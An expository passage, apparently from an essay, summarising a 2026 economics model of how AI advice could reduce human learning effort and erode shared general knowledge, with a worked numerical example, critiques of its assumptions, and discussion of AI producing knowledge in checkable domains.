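*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the problem to a whole society. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how an app stores notes, and knowledge of the particular case, such as whether this customer's phone has been offline. When people work to understand their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to try. AI gives advice about the particular case, so people try less.

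Let X be the precision of general knowledge, meaning 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. Human effort adds an amount c, and changes in the world then make some of the knowledge out of date. If v measures those changes, the next generation's precision X′ is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + v.

With v = 0.1 and c = 5, a precision of 5 stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice halves c to 2.5, precision gradually falls to about 3.9. c then falls again, because facts about a case are less useful to people with less general knowledge, so they make even less effort.

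How much knowledge is lost depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% drop in the benefit of effort reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If effort falls by more than that, knowledge can shrink toward zero, and always does once AI advice is accurate enough. More accurate advice therefore helps people at first, but beyond a certain level of accuracy it harms them in the long run. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

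*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the 4% threshold comes from the model's particular formulas and that nobody has measured the real response. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people cannot teach younger ones. The model also assumes that advice about a case is useless without general knowledge. That is too strong for many jobs, since people in Argentina who pasted in the assistant's whole reply still did well. The model gives a coherent account of how useful advice could erode shared knowledge, but it doesn't show how likely this is.

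### Learning without human examples

The most important objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension where AI models add their own amount to X + c each generation. If they add 1 unit, precision in the example above settles at about 2.7 even if people contribute nothing. If they add 5, it stays at 5. AI models already make discoveries in areas where a program can check the result, such as games, the search for faster algorithms, and formal proofs, and human examples matter much less in those areas.

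Cai argues that most professional work is different, because feedback on a legal analysis or a business strategy arrives late, is partly a matter of opinion, and depends on people acting on the advice. But models could learn more of this work without expert examples if someone found a way to make the results easier to check. Engineers at the note-taking company could let a model try the standard advice on test phones, including some with unsaved notes. Without an expert's example, and without a customer losing anything, the model could discover that reinstalling is dangerous. The company would still need people to judge cases that can't be tested this way, such as how generous to be with a customer whose story nobody can verify. Those people would provide examples and notice when the model gets a case wrong.
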